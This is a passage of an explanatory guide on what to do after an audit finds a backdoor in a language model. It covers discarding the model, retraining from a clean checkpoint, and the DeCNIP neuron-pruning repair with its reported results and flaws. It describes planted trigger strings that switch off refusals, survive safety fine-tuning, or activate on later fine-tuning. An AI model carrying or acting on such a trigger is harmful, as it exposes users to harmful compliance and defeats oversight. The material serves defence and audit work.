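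If an audit finds that a short string disables a model's refusals, that may be enough reason not to use the model, even if the cause is unknown. Someone choosing a model for a hospital does not need to know the cause. It matters more for deciding whether to accuse a developer and for finding other models that learned from the same data.

### After a positive verdict

The safest response is usually to discard the model and use one with a different training history. The tester should also send the file hash to the hosting site so that others can recognise copies.

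A developer who needs to keep the model can retrain it from a checkpoint that predates the poisoned data. This means removing the poisoned examples, training a new reward model and repeating PPO. If the SFT data also contained the trigger, the developer has to repeat SFT too.

Repairing the existing model is cheaper but less certain to work. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* concludes that ordinary safety fine-tuning does not reliably remove a backdoor, though more specialised training has reduced the risk in some models.

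*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) tests a more targeted repair called DeCNIP. DeCNIP searches for strings that make the model comply with harmful requests. It then finds the neurons whose activity changes most when those strings are present and greatly reduces the weights connected to those neurons. This affects 0.1% of neurons on average.

DeCNIP lowered the average attack success rate with the planted triggers from 65% to 2.5% across five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks. The triggers still worked about 10% of the time in Llama-2 7B, the family used in the competition. Safety fine-tuning lowered the rate to between 1% and 3% in the Gemma and Qwen models, but left it above 50% in both Llama models.

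The researchers kept only strings that reached at least 90% of the planted trigger's success rate, which a real tester couldn't calculate without knowing the trigger. None of the backdoors came from PPO. The paper also gives the factor for reducing the weights as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another, and reports that very low values badly damage the model.

The search also shows that blocking the planted string is not enough. Most of the strings it found were gibberish unrelated to the planted triggers, yet both kinds succeeded about 65% of the time on average. Some may have been ordinary jailbreaks, which the main results can't rule out because they include no matching search on clean models, but users would be exposed to them either way.

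After any repair or retraining, the tester should search the new model from scratch, because checking only the known trigger could miss others that still work. The final test should again use fresh prompts, and should check that the model still refuses plain harmful requests and remains useful. Anyone who fine-tunes the model later should repeat the audit. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning itself was the trigger, so the backdoor would stay inactive until then.
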